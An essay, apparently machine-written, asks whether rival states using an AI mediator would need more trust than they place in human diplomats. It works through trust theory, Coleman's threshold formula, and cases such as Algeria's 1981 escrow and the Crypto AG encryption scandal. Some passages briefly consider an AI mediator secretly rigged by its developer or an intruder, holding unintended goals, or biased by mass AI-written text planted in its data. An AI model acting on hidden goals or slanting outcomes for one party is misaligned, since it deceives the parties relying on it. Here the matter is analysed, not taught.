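# Does AI mediation demand more trust than human diplomats and intermediaries?

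## What a mediator is trusted to do, and how much trust that takes

In mediation, a third party helps rivals settle a dispute by reaching an agreement that each remains free to refuse. Between states, the mediator has usually been a diplomat, a neutral government or an international organisation. Mediators work alongside other intermediaries (anyone or anything that acts between two rivals), such as interpreters, envoys who carry messages and observers who watch a ceasefire line. States have long used such people without fully trusting them, because safeguards limit what any one of them can do. An AI mediator would be an AI system that both rivals use as their mediator, and the question is whether they would have to trust it more than they trust a person in the same role. That depends first on what they ask the mediator to do and what they could lose by asking.

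Governments already use AI to prepare for negotiations, which is a different role from mediating them. On 27 November 2026 Kirill Dmitriev, the Russian president's special envoy for investment and economic cooperation with foreign countries, told journalists that AI helps with this preparation. According to ПРАЙМ's *ИИ помогает готовиться к международным переговорам, заявил Дмитриев* (2026), a Russian news agency report, he described loading data into a neural network, asking what a diplomatic agreement would look like, and then asking how to make it reflect the Russian position more fully and with better arguments. He did not say which models he uses, but he added that nobody should rely on them alone and that a person must always check. His quoted words concern international negotiations in general, but the Ukrainian outlet РБК-Україна applied them to the peace talks with Ukraine in *У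 Путіна зізналися, що користуються ШІ для підготовки до переговорів з Україною* (2026), a plausible reading given his part in those talks.

A system in that role is a private adviser. If it drafts a bad clause, Dmitriev's staff can catch the mistake, and if they miss it, Russia bears the consequences. Ukraine does not have to trust the system. With a shared mediator, Kyiv would fear that someone had already made the request Dmitriev described, to tilt a text towards Moscow. The parties would also have to bargain over including a shared AI system, as they already do over human participants. In late November a source told РБК-Україна that Russia had agreed to let European states join multilateral talks, but the format of Europe's representation remained open.

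Mediators are taking up AI as a tool, with a human still acting as the intermediary. In its newsletter *A Peace Negotiator’s Guide to AI* (2026), the Open Knowledge Foundation (OKFN) announced a course for people who mediate conflicts. A candidate for UN Secretary-General took about the same position as Dmitriev. She said that AI can help diplomats with information, translation and analysis but cannot fully replace human contact in talks, according to *Кандидат на пост Генсека ООН заявила, что ИИ не заменит дипломатов* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet RT.

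### Five tasks and what each one exposes

It is not much use to say that rivals trust or distrust a mediator without saying what they trust the mediator to do. The political scientist Russell Hardin held that trust has three parts, in that A trusts B to do X. In *Trust in Society*, the sociologist Karen Cook explains this with the example of a house-sitter, whom I might trust with my money, my mail and my cat while I am away, but not with my car or my child. Rivals can ask an intermediary to do at least five different things, and the harm they risk differs for each.

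The most modest task is interpreting, which means putting one side's words into the other's language. The main danger is error. An interpreter who turns a conditional offer into an unconditional one, or a warning into a threat, can do damage without anyone intending harm. An interpreter also hears everything, so there is some danger of leaks.

Carrying messages adds the risk that the go-between will lie. Rivals use a go-between when they are not speaking to each other, so neither can easily find out whether it has distorted a message. Leaks also matter more in this role, because the carrier learns things that one side has told it in confidence. *Building Trust in Peace Mediation* (Gehrig, Buchanan and colleagues, 2023), a review of evidence for the United States Institute of Peace, lists what a party can lose by making a conciliatory signal, including prestige, a bargaining position, and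 intelligence about its own strength or resources. A party can lose the same things through a leak, without any conciliation. If a government tells the carrier the least it would accept and the other side finds out, the government will probably get no more than that.

When the intermediary begins proposing terms, favouritism becomes the chief worry. There are usually many possible agreements that both sides would prefer to no agreement, and whoever chooses which one to propose does much to decide how the gain is divided. A party can always say no, which limits its losses as long as it understands the terms and has been told the truth about its rival. But it cannot see the better proposal that an honest mediator would have made. A mediator may also favour the outcome it wants itself, rather than either side. Gehrig and colleagues list pushing one's own solution and striving for an agreement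 at all costs among the kinds of misconduct that undermine mediators, and one interviewee compared such mediators to strikers trying to score a quick goal when they should be refereeing the match.

After an agreement is signed, someone has to judge whether the parties are complying with it, such as whether a column of trucks was a supply convoy or a breach. Error and favouritism can do more harm at this stage than during the talks, because a false finding of breach gives the other side a justification to resume fighting, and a missed breach leaves the victim exposed while it still believes it is safe. A party that rejects the verdict also looks like the one breaking the deal. States accept these risks because the alternative is to take a rival's word that it is complying. Gehrig and colleagues found that observers, guarantors and monitoring teams can raise confidence where people doubt that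 the stronger side will carry out its part.

The last task is enforcement, and a party that accepts it gives up the power to refuse. An intermediary that can release frozen funds, impose a penalty or lock a weapons store on its own authority is no longer a mediator in the strict sense. The distinction is less clear in practice. Power mediation, as practitioners call it, uses bargaining, pressure and persuasion to bring parties to a deal. It has moved stuck talks forward, but one practitioner in the same review warned of a "trust backlash" when parties feel that someone is manipulating the process.

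Among humans, different people tend to do these tasks. A single AI system could do all five, and moving it from the first to the last might take only a change in its permissions. Even if there are good reasons to let it interpret, letting it enforce would need a separate justification.

### Trust and mere reliance

Trusting an intermediary means expecting it to do its task and, because of that expectation, accepting the risk that it will do harm instead. This is close to what Gehrig and colleagues call cognitive trust, or trust from the head. They trace it to three sources: belief in the other's competence, which may rest on reputation alone; a calculation that the other fears the consequences of breaking its word or expects a reward for keeping it; and knowledge from watching the other behave over time. Affective trust, or trust from the heart, rests on a bond that grows out of shared wants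 or a perception that the other is honest and means well.

Rival states can achieve a fair amount with the first kind of trust, predictability. It makes dealing with someone less risky without requiring any confidence in their sincerity, and a party can trust one aspect of a counterpart's behaviour while suspecting another. Mediators make use of this. Two enemies who do not trust each other at all may each trust the mediator, who then serves as what the review calls a "repository of trust" until something better develops.

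Gehrig and colleagues nonetheless think that peace mediation has neglected emotion. The mediators they consulted put great weight on rapport, including the kind that forms over meals and during breaks, and suggested that nobody can fake empathy. If they are right, an AI mediator starts with a disadvantage that competence cannot remove. Their testimony deserves some weight because they are describing their own craft, but it doesn't establish how parties would respond to a machine.

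Philosophers first ask whether "trust" is the right word for how people regard a machine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* presents Annette Baier's distinction, the best known, which defines trust as the kind of reliance that someone can betray. If my alarm clock breaks, I am disappointed, but it has not betrayed me. Much of the later debate is about whether betrayal is possible only if the trusted party acts from goodwill, from an interest in keeping the relationship going, or from moral integrity. Risk-assessment views require no particular motive. They hold that to trust someone is to judge that the risk of relying on them is low. Critics object that these views don't distinguish trust from the way we rely on a clock.

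The risk-assessment view is the more useful starting point for rival states. They have always dealt with mediators whose goodwill they doubted, so a definition that made goodwill essential would imply that they had hardly ever trusted a mediator. But part of Baier's distinction is worth keeping. A broken clock's errors have nothing to do with anyone's interests, whereas a mediator's errors can lean in a direction that suits somebody. An AI system's errors can too, if its developer, its operator or an intruder has arranged it, or if training has left it with goals that nobody intended. A state that treats the system as a mere tool will ask how often it makes mistakes, which is the wrong measure because it doesn't show whether the mistakes favor anyone. Suppose the system mishandles one clause in a hundred. If the bad clauses fall at random, careful reading will mostly fix the problem. But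 if the bad clause is always the one about withdrawal lines, and always bad in the same direction, the state has lost the negotiation even though the system was 99% accurate.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, past a certain point, the more one monitors and constrains someone, the less one trusts them. This is mostly useful for rivals, because they can rely on checks in place of trust they don't have.

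### The trust threshold

The sociologist James Coleman, in *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems*, treated the decision to trust as a bet. One of his examples is a Norwegian shipowner who telephoned the London merchant bank Hambros late on a Friday because an Amsterdam shipyard would not release his ship without £200,000 in cash. The manager at Hambros telexed a bank in Amsterdam, and within three minutes the money was at the yard's disposal, without a contract or any paperwork. The Amsterdam bank trusted Hambros, which knew the shipowner, though it would not have trusted him directly. Coleman's rule is to place trust when the ratio of the chance of winning to the chance of losing is greater than the ratio of the possible loss to the possible gain.

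The same rule works for a state deciding whether to use a mediator. Let G be what faithful mediation would gain it compared with having no mediator, L what it would lose by betrayal, measured from the same starting point, and p the probability that the mediator performs faithfully. On average the state comes out ahead if pG is larger than (1 − p)L, which rearranges to

p > L / (G + L).

The right-hand side is the trust threshold, the lowest probability of faithful performance at which using the intermediary is worth the risk. Some invented numbers illustrate how it changes.

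| Situation | G | L | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betrayal would cost little | 10 | 5 | 1/3 |
| Betrayal would cost a great deal | 10 | 40 | 0.8 |
| The same, but checks catch 75% of betrayals before they do harm | 10 | 40, of which 10 gets through on average | 0.5 |
| No checks, but the alternative to mediation is much worse | 40 | 40 | 0.5 |

In the first row, the state should go ahead even if it thinks betrayal is almost twice as likely as not, because little is at stake. The third row assumes that a betrayal caught in time leaves the state where it would have been without a mediator. Only a quarter of betrayals then do any damage, so the average loss from a betrayal falls from 40 to 10, and the trust required is 10 / (10 + 10) = 0.5.

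The fourth row reaches the same threshold for a less comforting reason. G measures the gain over having no mediator, so it rises if the alternative is a longer war. L may also fall, since the state now measures its losses from a worse position. A desperate government can therefore be right to use a mediator that a secure government would be right to reject, even though the mediator is no more honest and a betrayal may do as much harm as before.

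Three complications affect the comparison with human mediators. First, Coleman's rule assumes no aversion to risk, and governments that face ruin if the bet goes wrong will want a margin above the threshold. Second, the threshold approaches 1 as L grows. With G at 10 and L at 990, it is 0.99. Third, each of the two rivals has its own G, L and p, so a mediator they share has to clear both thresholds. News that the mediator leans towards one side will raise that side's p and lower the other's, and the side with more to lose will usually be harder to satisfy.

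### Two meanings of "more trust"

The claim that an AI mediator would need more trust than a diplomat could mean that more is at risk, which raises the threshold, or that there is less evidence of good faith, which makes the same threshold harder to reach. The sociologist Carol Heimer's work supports separating the two. In Cook's summary, Heimer holds that how much trust a situation requires depends on how vulnerable a person is to the other party and how uncertain they are about it. Vulnerability determines L and therefore the threshold, while uncertainty affects whether anyone has grounds for believing that p is high enough.

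The two senses can give different answers, and with an AI mediator they often would. Suppose an AI interpreter is used at talks over fishing quotas, where a betrayal would do little harm and the threshold is 1/3. If one delegation suspects that the other's engineers have had access to the system, and can't check, it might put p at 0.3 and refuse to use it. Suppose also that a neutral inspectorate has judged compliance with an arms agreement for thirty years. A betrayal there would do great harm and the threshold is 0.8, but the inspectorate's record might justify a p of 0.9, in which case the parties would be right to keep relying on it. The interpreter needs less trust than the inspectorate in the first sense, because its threshold is lower, but more in the second, because the delegation's p falls short of that threshold.

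Heimer observed that people in traditional societies mostly try to reduce uncertainty about one another, while people in modern ones more often reduce their vulnerability, through enforceable contracts or insurance. Rivals could reduce their vulnerability to an AI mediator by limiting it to tasks where they can still refuse the result. That lowers the threshold without requiring any insight into the system. Audits of the AI mainly reduce uncertainty, by giving the parties better grounds for their estimate of p.

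That estimate also depends on what the intermediary stands to lose. Coleman distinguished an adviser, who loses only credibility if the advice is wrong, from a guarantor such as Hambros, which would have lost £200,000 of its own money. Outsiders can see that both have a reason to be careful. It is much less clear what an AI system would lose in either position.

Evidence of good faith has a further weakness, which the social scientists Michael Bacharach and Diego Gambetta call the secondary problem of trust: before relying on signs that someone is trustworthy, people have to decide whether to trust those signs. A sign that a dishonest mediator could display as easily as an honest one does not change p. This problem is serious for AI mediators. Gehrig and colleagues list friendliness, patience, tact, good questions and a clear explanation of the process among the qualities that build trust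 in a mediator. A human mediator needs some effort to keep these up for months, and people who know the mediator can vouch for them. A language model can produce all of them on request, no matter who controls it.

A track record is harder to fake, but it builds slowly. To be 95% confident that a mediator fails less than once in a hundred cases, one would need to see about 300 cases in a row without a failure, and no human diplomat has such a record. An AI system could run through 300 simulated disputes in a day, but the result would be useful only if the system behaved the same way in a real dispute.

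## How rivals limit the trust they place in interpreters, envoys and neutral states

Because few human intermediaries have a track record long enough to rely on, states set up the work so that anyone who makes a mistake or cheats will probably get caught, or can't do much harm before then. These arrangements differ by role, and some have failed badly.

### Interpreters

When leaders who speak different languages hold a formal meeting, each normally brings an interpreter. At the American-Soviet summits of the 1980s, each interpreter translated his own leader's words into the other language, so Ronald Reagan heard Mikhail Gorbachev through a Soviet official. Reagan's interpreter reduced the risk by listening for errors. Alexander Akalovsky, who worked for five American presidents, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Summit Interpreters Must Fight Own Battle of Words* (1987) that an interpreter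 should stop the other side from distorting what the president said, and should correct the other interpreter's mistakes so that the president reacts to what his counterpart actually said.

When each side brings its own interpreter, neither interpreter has to be neutral. Pavel Palazhchenko, who interpreted for Gorbachev, explained in Arms Control Today's *Translating Goals Into Agreements* (2019) that interpreters in the Soviet foreign ministry were diplomats and would take a leader's request to keep something secret as an order. Each side accepted that the other's interpreter was loyal to the other side, and relied on its own to notice if that loyalty affected the translation.

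Palazhchenko also described a slower check, the exchange of official translations. In 1981 he began interpreting at the first talks on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, which failed after a little over two years. The delegations read each other formal statements, whose wording might end up in a treaty, and exchanged official translations a couple of days later to make sure both sides understood the terms in the same way. They did not check conversation at receptions this way. It was exploratory, and anyone could deny it or back out of it later.

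An interpreter can misstate a country's position by getting one word wrong. In 1990 George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev were discussing an "Open Skies" arrangement, under which each country could fly over the other to check compliance with arms agreements. They disagreed about whether the inspecting country or the inspected country should supply the aircraft. Gorbachev's interpreter, Igor Korchilov, said "verifying party" instead of "verified party", which gave away the Soviet position. As he recalled in NPR's *The pressures of being an interpreter at a high-stakes summit*, everyone in the room froze, and Gorbachev immediately denied having said it. The mistake was embarrassing but did little harm, because a spoken sentence bound nobody and Gorbachev was there to correct it.

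A mistake in public is harder to take back. At a press conference in 1967, the Soviet premier Aleksei Kosygin was asked whether West Germany would sign the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. His interpreter, Viktor Sukhodrev, translated his answer as saying that he didn't know, "but they will have to". The West German government took this as a threat. Akalovsky, then in Moscow, received an urgent cable asking for the exact words. The Russian text published the next morning settled the matter, though only after the uproar. It showed that Kosygin had said only that signing would be in West Germany's interest. Sukhodrev admitted to Akalovsky that he had made a mistake.

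The Los Angeles Times reported that the Soviet interpreter, Sukhodrev, was the only interpreter present at some meetings during Richard Nixon's administration. Harry Obst, who interpreted for seven presidents, said in NPR's *Trump's Recently Disclosed Putin Conversation Is 'Nixon All Over Again'* that Nixon did without his own interpreter because he and Henry Kissinger didn't want the secretary of state, William Rogers, to know what they were discussing. Interpreters write the reports of such meetings, so no American record exists of what Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev said when only the Soviet interpreter was there.

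Nixon trusted Sukhodrev to do one thing, which was not to tell Rogers, and on that point a Soviet official was the safer choice. This doesn't mean Nixon trusted the Soviets more than his own government. By relying on Sukhodrev, he gave up the check on accuracy and the record. Obst complained about the missing record, not about anything Sukhodrev did, but without an American in the room, nobody in Washington could have shown whether the translation was faithful.

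The same thing seems to have happened more recently with Steve Witkoff, Donald Trump's envoy, who doesn't speak Russian and used Kremlin interpreters at several meetings with Vladimir Putin, according to officials who spoke to NBC News. One Western official pointed out that Witkoff could not follow anything the Russians said among themselves (Fenbert, 2025, *Witkoff uses Kremlin translators in meetings with Putin, NBC reports*). Michael McFaul, a former US ambassador to Moscow who speaks Russian, said he had listened to Kremlin and American interpreters at the same meeting and that "the language is never the same". The White House replied that Witkoff followed all security protocols in coordination with the State Department, which doesn't address his use of Kremlin interpreters. Bringing a second interpreter takes very little effort compared with what is at stake in a war. If officials skip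 even this safeguard when it is inconvenient, they probably won't keep up more laborious ones.

### Message channels

States that have broken off relations often still need to exchange messages. A protecting power is a third state that takes over some of the diplomatic and consular work between them, with the consent of all the states involved. Switzerland has held this mandate for the United States in Iran since 21 May 1980, according to the Swiss foreign ministry's page *Bilateral relations Switzerland–Iran*. It looks after American citizens there and connects the American and Iranian foreign ministries through a confidential channel.

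The Swiss channel between the United States and Iran survived the war that began with US and Israeli air strikes on Iran on 28 February 2026. Two days later, the Swiss foreign ministry told Reuters (2026) that the channel was open to both parties and worked in both directions. On 11 March the Swiss closed their embassy in Tehran and the last staff left, but the ministry said in a statement carried by Space War that it would keep passing messages "that the parties consider useful". In April, after consultations with Iran and the United States, a team of four returned to prepare a gradual reopening (FDFA, 2026).

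The parties are protected mostly by how little Switzerland needs to know to carry their messages. If Washington leaves its fallback position out of a message, Swiss diplomats cannot leak it. Each side can also send the same message by another route and compare the replies, and can stop using the Swiss channel at any time.

Distortion is harder to rule out, because a carrier who explains a message has some influence over how the recipient reads it. According to Swissinfo's *‘Crown jewel’ or diplomatic relic?*, the Swiss pass on official American messages, occasionally with some explanation of the context, but nobody outside knows quite what this explanation involves because the ministry says almost nothing about it.

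Secrecy also means that outsiders can't use the channel to settle a dispute. After Iran fired drones and missiles at Israel in April 2024, Tehran claimed to have given the United States and several neighbouring countries 72 hours' notice. According to Swissinfo's *Iran-Israel tensions*, Washington said it heard only through Switzerland, and only once the attack was under way. Neither government accused the Swiss of anything. A dated record of messages, if both had agreed to release it, could have shown at least what went through Switzerland and when.

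### Algeria and the hostages

Sending messages is fairly safe because neither side has to hand anything over. The United States and Iran had a harder problem in 1980, when Iran held 52 Americans and the United States had frozen Iranian assets. Whichever government delivered first would have nothing left to bargain with if the other then refused.

Algeria, which had relations with both the United States and Iran, agreed to act as go-between. It had shown little sympathy for Iran's demand for $23 billion, but it had not condemned Iran either. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why Algeria was apt choice as intermediary on hostages* (1981) gives this as a reason both countries could work with it. Washington kept Algeria's role narrow. In November 1980 a State Department spokesman called it an intermediary, "not mediator or adviser", according to NZPA-Reuter's *Envoys to present hostage terms*.

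The two enemies concluded a detailed agreement without meeting. Algerian officials negotiated separately with each delegation in Algiers. Elizabeth Colton, who covered the talks for ABC News, recounts for the Stimson Center that the two sides also signed separately, with the American deputy secretary of state signing at the US ambassador's residence. The signal to let the plane leave went to Tehran only after Algeria had confirmed both signatures. The agreement took the form of a statement by the mediator, the Government of Algeria's *General Declaration* (1981), in which Algeria declares that the two governments have made "interdependent commitments" based on what each formally accepted.

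The money went into escrow, which means that a third party holds it until an agreed condition is met. The Government of Algeria set out the steps in the same declaration:

1. A central bank holds the Iranian assets in escrow.
2. The 52 Americans leave Iran.
3. The Algerian government certifies to its own central bank that they have left safely.
4. The Algerian central bank instructs the bank holding the assets to transfer them immediately.

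This arrangement required very little trust from either side. Neither had to rely on the other's promise, whether that was Washington's to pay once the hostages were home or Iran's to release them once it had the money, which had already left American control. Both had to trust Algeria, but only to report one fact, which the Americans could check within hours by counting the passengers. Algeria didn't hold the money. It could have caused a disaster by certifying falsely, but everyone would have known by the next day that Algeria was responsible.

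Escrow could not cover the rest of the bargain, which included ending lawsuits and sending claims to arbitration, and would take years to carry out. Even an honest mediator can't make the parties keep promises that run for years. Days after the release, a spokesman for the new Reagan administration said it would have to study the agreements before committing to them. According to a note to the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in Algeria*, the Algerian government was deeply concerned and asked for an explanation as soon as possible.

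### A ceasefire with two meanings

In early April 2026, Pakistan helped to broker a ceasefire between the United States and Iran, but the parties left it vague whether the ceasefire covered Lebanon, where Israel was fighting Hezbollah. Pakistan's prime minister, Shehbaz Sharif, announced that it did. The next day the US vice president, JD Vance, told reporters that it did not. Pamuk and Jones (2026), in *US did not agree that ceasefire would cover Lebanon, Vance says*, quote him as blaming a "legitimate misunderstanding" on Iran's part. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, insisted that the terms were clear, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s Iran ceasefire hinges on Israel halting attacks on Hezbollah in Lebanon*.

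The mediator and one of the parties publicly disagreed on the central question of where the shooting had to stop. Pakistan may have told Tehran more than Washington had agreed to, or Washington may have changed its mind. Perhaps everyone was sincere and each heard what it hoped to hear. An outsider can't tell which happened, and Iran may not have been able to either, because it had relied on a go-between.

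Multiple versions of a document can add to this confusion. Iran released a ten-point plan as a basis for talks, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the Farsi text included the phrase "acceptance of enrichment", a reference to Iran's nuclear programme, while the English text that Iranian diplomats gave to journalists did not. Fortune (2026) counted a series of such plans, with differences that often seemed to depend on the language. The missile negotiators of the 1980s exchanged official translations to catch such discrepancies.

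The first paragraph of the Islamabad memorandum of 17 June, published in NPR's *Read the full text of Trump's preliminary U.S.-Iran agreement* (2026), ends military operations "on all fronts, including in Lebanon", and mentions Lebanon twice more. Sharif, the mediator, signed the memorandum along with Trump and the Iranian president, so he was a witness to its exact text. Talks on the final deal were to start only after the two sides had begun to carry out five of the memorandum's paragraphs, including those on the ceasefire, the American naval blockade and Iran's frozen funds. This gave each side some evidence of the other's conduct before it committed further.

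The text removed one ambiguity, but it did not bring peace. Israel's prime minister said that Israel was not bound by it, although the wording covered the signatories' "allies". Within two weeks the United States blamed Iran for drone attacks on two ships and struck back (Davenport, 2026, *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks*). After the June talks in Switzerland, which Pakistan and Qatar mediated, the two sides again gave different accounts of their nuclear discussions. By 1 December the process had been at an impasse for months, though Qatar was still in contact with all parties, according to Naharnet's *Mediator Qatar says efforts ongoing to revive US-Iran talks* (2026). A written agreement can show that one side has broken a promise, but the other side still needs some way to respond.

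### Why parties accept a particular mediator

None of these safeguards explains why Iran accepted Algeria in 1980, or why the United States and Iran both accept Qatar now. In *Constructing the Legitimacy of Mediators*, a July 2026 paper for the Finnish peace foundation CMI, the political scientist Sarah Stroup treats the acceptance of mediators as a question of legitimacy. She defines legitimacy as a subjective belief that an actor's involvement is rightful, which leads people to defer to that actor. She argues that a mediator's legitimacy depends on who is judging it, and that two parties may accept the same mediator for different reasons.

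Stroup distinguishes six grounds on which mediators claim authority. One is an institutional position, such as that of a government-appointed envoy. Others are commitment to principles like impartiality and consent, proven expertise, and a network of relationships. Resources can also help, since a powerful mediator can offer incentives or apply pressure, but they can make the mediator look threatening. Finally, personal attributes such as religion, professional background or national origin may appeal to a particular party. Stroup suggests that a state in a dispute with another state might look for institutional authority, while a separatist group trying to join negotiations might care more about expertise.

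Mediators often promote themselves on grounds other than impartiality. Stroup reviewed the websites, annual reports and strategic plans of 35 private mediation and dialogue groups. Thirty-one heavily emphasized their expertise and 32 their humility, meaning that they support local people instead of imposing solutions. Only 13 gave impartiality the same prominence. Among states, Türkiye based its role between Russia and Ukraine in 2022 on strong economic ties with both, and US secretary of state Marco Rubio argued in 2025 that only the United States could bring Putin to the table.

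These are the mediators' own claims, so they don't show what the parties believed, but they do fit the cases. Algeria got the role through its diplomatic relations with both sides and didn't need either side to like it. Stroup herself points out a drawback of legitimacy. When more mediators are available, a party can go "forum shopping" for one that won't press it on difficult questions. If one party is enthusiastic about a mediator, its rival may therefore have reason to be wary.

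Legitimacy helps a mediator gain access, but it is poor evidence of how the mediator will use that access. People can sincerely believe in someone's good standing and still be wrong, especially when they base that belief on national origin. The CIA exploited this kind of mistake for several decades.

### Crypto AG

Crypto AG was a Swiss company that sold encryption machines, which governments used to communicate with their embassies and armed forces. According to the National Security Archive, an arrangement from the early 1950s let the US National Security Agency decide which countries got machines whose encryption it could break and which got secure ones. In 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought the company for $5.75 million.

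From then on the two agencies and the NSA controlled almost everything the company did, from hiring to the choice of sales targets, as a Washington Post investigation carried by the Daily Herald found. They also sabotaged the algorithms the machines used to scramble messages. A customer would have noticed nothing wrong, because the embassy at the other end could still decrypt the message and an ordinary eavesdropper got gibberish. But the codebreakers in the United States and Germany knew about the weakness and could read the text.

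More than 100 countries bought these machines, and their money went to two foreign intelligence services that were reading their secrets. Swissinfo's *Swiss intelligence benefited from CIA-Crypto spying affair* describes the firm as doing business under the guise of Swiss neutrality. The customers included Iran, India, Pakistan, the Vatican and several Latin American juntas, according to DW's *US, Germany spied on countries via Swiss firm* (2020).

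Two of the operation's successes directly involved mediation. In 1978, while President Jimmy Carter mediated between Egypt and Israel at Camp David, the NSA was monitoring Egyptian President Anwar Sadat's communications with Cairo, according to the Post's investigation, reprinted by The News International. Sadat didn't know that the mediator's government had this advantage, so he couldn't account for it.

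The other success was the hostage crisis. Carter used to telephone the NSA's director, Bobby Inman, to ask how Iran's leaders were reacting to the latest messages sent through Algeria, and Inman said his agency could answer about 85% of the time. The escrow was designed so that neither side had to trust the other, but the United States was reading much of what Iran's leaders thought of its offers. Even if Algeria was a perfectly honest go-between, Iran was bargaining at a disadvantage because of a weakness in equipment that the settlement's safeguards did not cover. It's hard to say how much this changed the terms.

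Several people came close to exposing the operation. In 1977 Syrian diplomatic messages suddenly became unreadable, and the NSA complained. Peter Frutiger, an engineer at Crypto, had gone to Damascus to handle complaints about the machines and had apparently fixed their vulnerabilities without permission from headquarters. The chief executive fired him. The News International's *The intelligence coup of the century-6*, part of the same reprinted investigation, adds that the CIA was furious because it would have preferred to keep him on the payroll and quiet. In 1992 Iran detained a Crypto representative for several months. The BND reportedly paid a million dollars to free him. It left the operation the following year, but the CIA stayed until the company was liquidated in 2018.

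Swiss institutions did no better at exposing the truth. *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020), a translated summary of a Swiss parliamentary committee's findings, establishes that Switzerland's foreign intelligence service learned in autumn 1993 who owned the firm and that it was exporting weak machines. The service kept this secret and began learning to break the machines too, eventually with American consent. The Swiss federal police investigated the company in 1994 and 1995 but had to give up without establishing who owned it, although the intelligence service already knew. No defence minister heard about it until 2019. Between 2011 and 2014, the intelligence service also destroyed some correspondence with foreign partner services that it was required to keep. The public learned the whole story in February 2020, half a century after the purchase.

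The Soviet Union and China never bought from Crypto. Swiss authorities did, but they could inspect the devices and even influence their design, and the Swiss committee received assurances that Crypto had never sold them weak ones. A different Swiss firm, which the broadcaster SRF later identified as Omnisec, did sell insecure machines to the federal government. The defence ministry found out some time between 2002 and 2008 and took steps to fix the problem. Inspecting the machines, or choosing not to use them, protected states better than relying on the maker's nationality.

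The case is strong evidence that a long-standing human institution can be unsafe even when people notice something is wrong. Frutiger worked it out, Iran was suspicious enough to jail a salesman, and Swiss intelligence had reliable information. The other customers still got no warning, because the people who knew had reasons to keep quiet and those who only suspected could not prove anything.

But Crypto AG supplied equipment, and nobody had asked it to carry offers or judge compliance, so it was not a typical neutral intermediary. The scandal involved a company and an intelligence service, and it is not evidence that the Swiss diplomats who pass messages between Washington and Tehran have abused their position. We know about this operation because a secret CIA history reached journalists, and we can't tell how common such operations are because there is no way to count the ones that stayed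 secret.

People deceived Crypto AG's customers through a machine whose inner workings the buyers could not check. A rigged AI mediator would pose much the same problem, so the case is a warning about AI mediators as well as human ones. Whether rivals could examine such a system well enough, as inspectors try to do with machines in arms control, is a separate technical question.

### Six safeguards

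Between them, these cases supply six ways of using an intermediary without trusting it fully, each with its own weakness:

- **Duplication.** Two people with different employers do the same job, and each can expose the other's mistakes. This works only if both are in the room, and only if they don't share the same fault. Two governments that each brought a Crypto machine to check the other's would have gained nothing.
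- **Limited disclosure.** A party tells the intermediary only what the task requires, which puts a ceiling on the damage from a leak. The price is that a mediator who doesn't know what either side would accept may miss a deal that both would have taken.
- **Written confirmation.** Both sides compare an exact text, in both languages, before relying on it. It catches misunderstandings, but it takes time. The correction to Kosygin's answer came overnight, whereas the ceasefire's coverage of Lebanon took about ten weeks to get into a signed document.
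- **Escrow.** A third party holds what one side owes until the other has performed. It is best suited to a single exchange that depends on a fact anyone can observe, such as whether 52 people have left a country, and it does little for promises that take years to fulfil.
- **The right to refuse.** A party can reject a proposal or stop using the channel, though this helps less if it has been misled. Sadat could have turned down anything Carter put to him, but he didn't know that the Americans were reading his messages.
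- **Exposure to punishment.** An intermediary who cheats loses something. Stephanie van Reigersberg, who ran the State Department's interpreting division, told the Los Angeles Times that she had never heard of an interpreter leaking, and that nobody who did so could expect to stay in the profession. Of course, she would not have heard of a leak that nobody traced. Punishment deters only those who expect to be caught and have something to lose, which is why formal models of mediation pay so much attention to what the mediator wants.

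## Three answers: more trust, less trust, or trust that depends on the task

The six safeguards developed around human intermediaries, and writers on AI mediation disagree about how many would still work if the mediator were a machine. Some think rivals would lose most of these protections and would have to trust the machine more to make up for it. Others think rivals could control a machine more tightly than they have ever controlled a diplomat, and so would need less trust. Many professional mediators would let an AI system do some of a mediator's work but not the rest.

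### The case for more trust

This argument is mostly scattered through warnings from people who work in mediation, few of whom state it as a thesis. Put together, it has four steps:

1. Rivals can use an intermediary they distrust only because safeguards limit the harm it can do.
2. Those safeguards rely on ordinary facts about people. Others can roughly guess a person's motives and find out who employs them. A person works on only a few disputes at a time, and one who cheats risks a career or worse.
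3. An AI system differs in each respect. Nobody can see its reasons, its maker or a rival may have altered it, one fault reaches every dispute it handles, and it loses nothing by betrayal.
4. Rivals who replace a person with such a system therefore give up protection, and unless they find a substitute, they have to rely on trust.

The worry about hidden reasons is partly about bias. In *New Directions in Mediation & Conflict Resolution* (2025), which drew on roundtables with mediators, officials and technology companies, Dialogue Action points out that most language models come from the United States and learned mainly from English-language, Western sources. Researchers know that the models are biased but don't understand how the bias affects the models' work. Human mediators are biased too, as Dialogue Action concedes, but parties usually know where a person's bias comes from. At Camp David,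 Sadat knew that Carter was the president of the United States and could allow for that, even if he didn't know about the intercepted messages. A government using a language model may know that the model is biased without knowing which clause the bias affects.

Mediators also rely on discretion. According to Dialogue Action, talks sometimes move forward because a person holds information back or tells a partial truth, which parties accept from people but may not from a machine. The negotiators of the Good Friday Agreement in Northern Ireland left some of its wording vague on purpose because they could not otherwise have agreed on a text. If an AI mediator drafted a clause like that, a party would have to decide whether the vagueness was tact, a mistake or a favour to the other side. The party could ask the system to explain, but it would have no more reason to trust the explanation than the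 clause.

A rival might not even need access to the system to bias it. It could use AI to write thousands of social media posts or dozens of news articles that push one position, and so bias the data a model draws on. Anyone who then asked the model what the public would accept could get the answer the rival wanted. This would take only a large amount of text, whereas the CIA and the BND had to buy Crypto AG to control its machines.

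The developer might also bias the system without meaning to. At a Harvard discussion in May 2025, Martin Wählisch, who used to lead the innovation team in the UN's political and peacebuilding department, warned that the large companies behind AI models may inadvertently build their own interests into mediation tools (Belfer Center, *AI and the Future of Conflict Resolution*). Mathen and Sharma (2025), in *Re-Programming Peace*, which drew on that discussion, worry more that powerful actors may deliberately use AI tools to advance their own interests and so undermine trust in peace processes.

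Rivals may be unable to agree on a system. Dialogue Action predicts arguments over which AI to use. It says data could split into two pools, one for the United States and its allies and one for China and its allies, and parties could shop for whichever tools favour them. That would be a version of the forum shopping that Stroup describes among human mediators.

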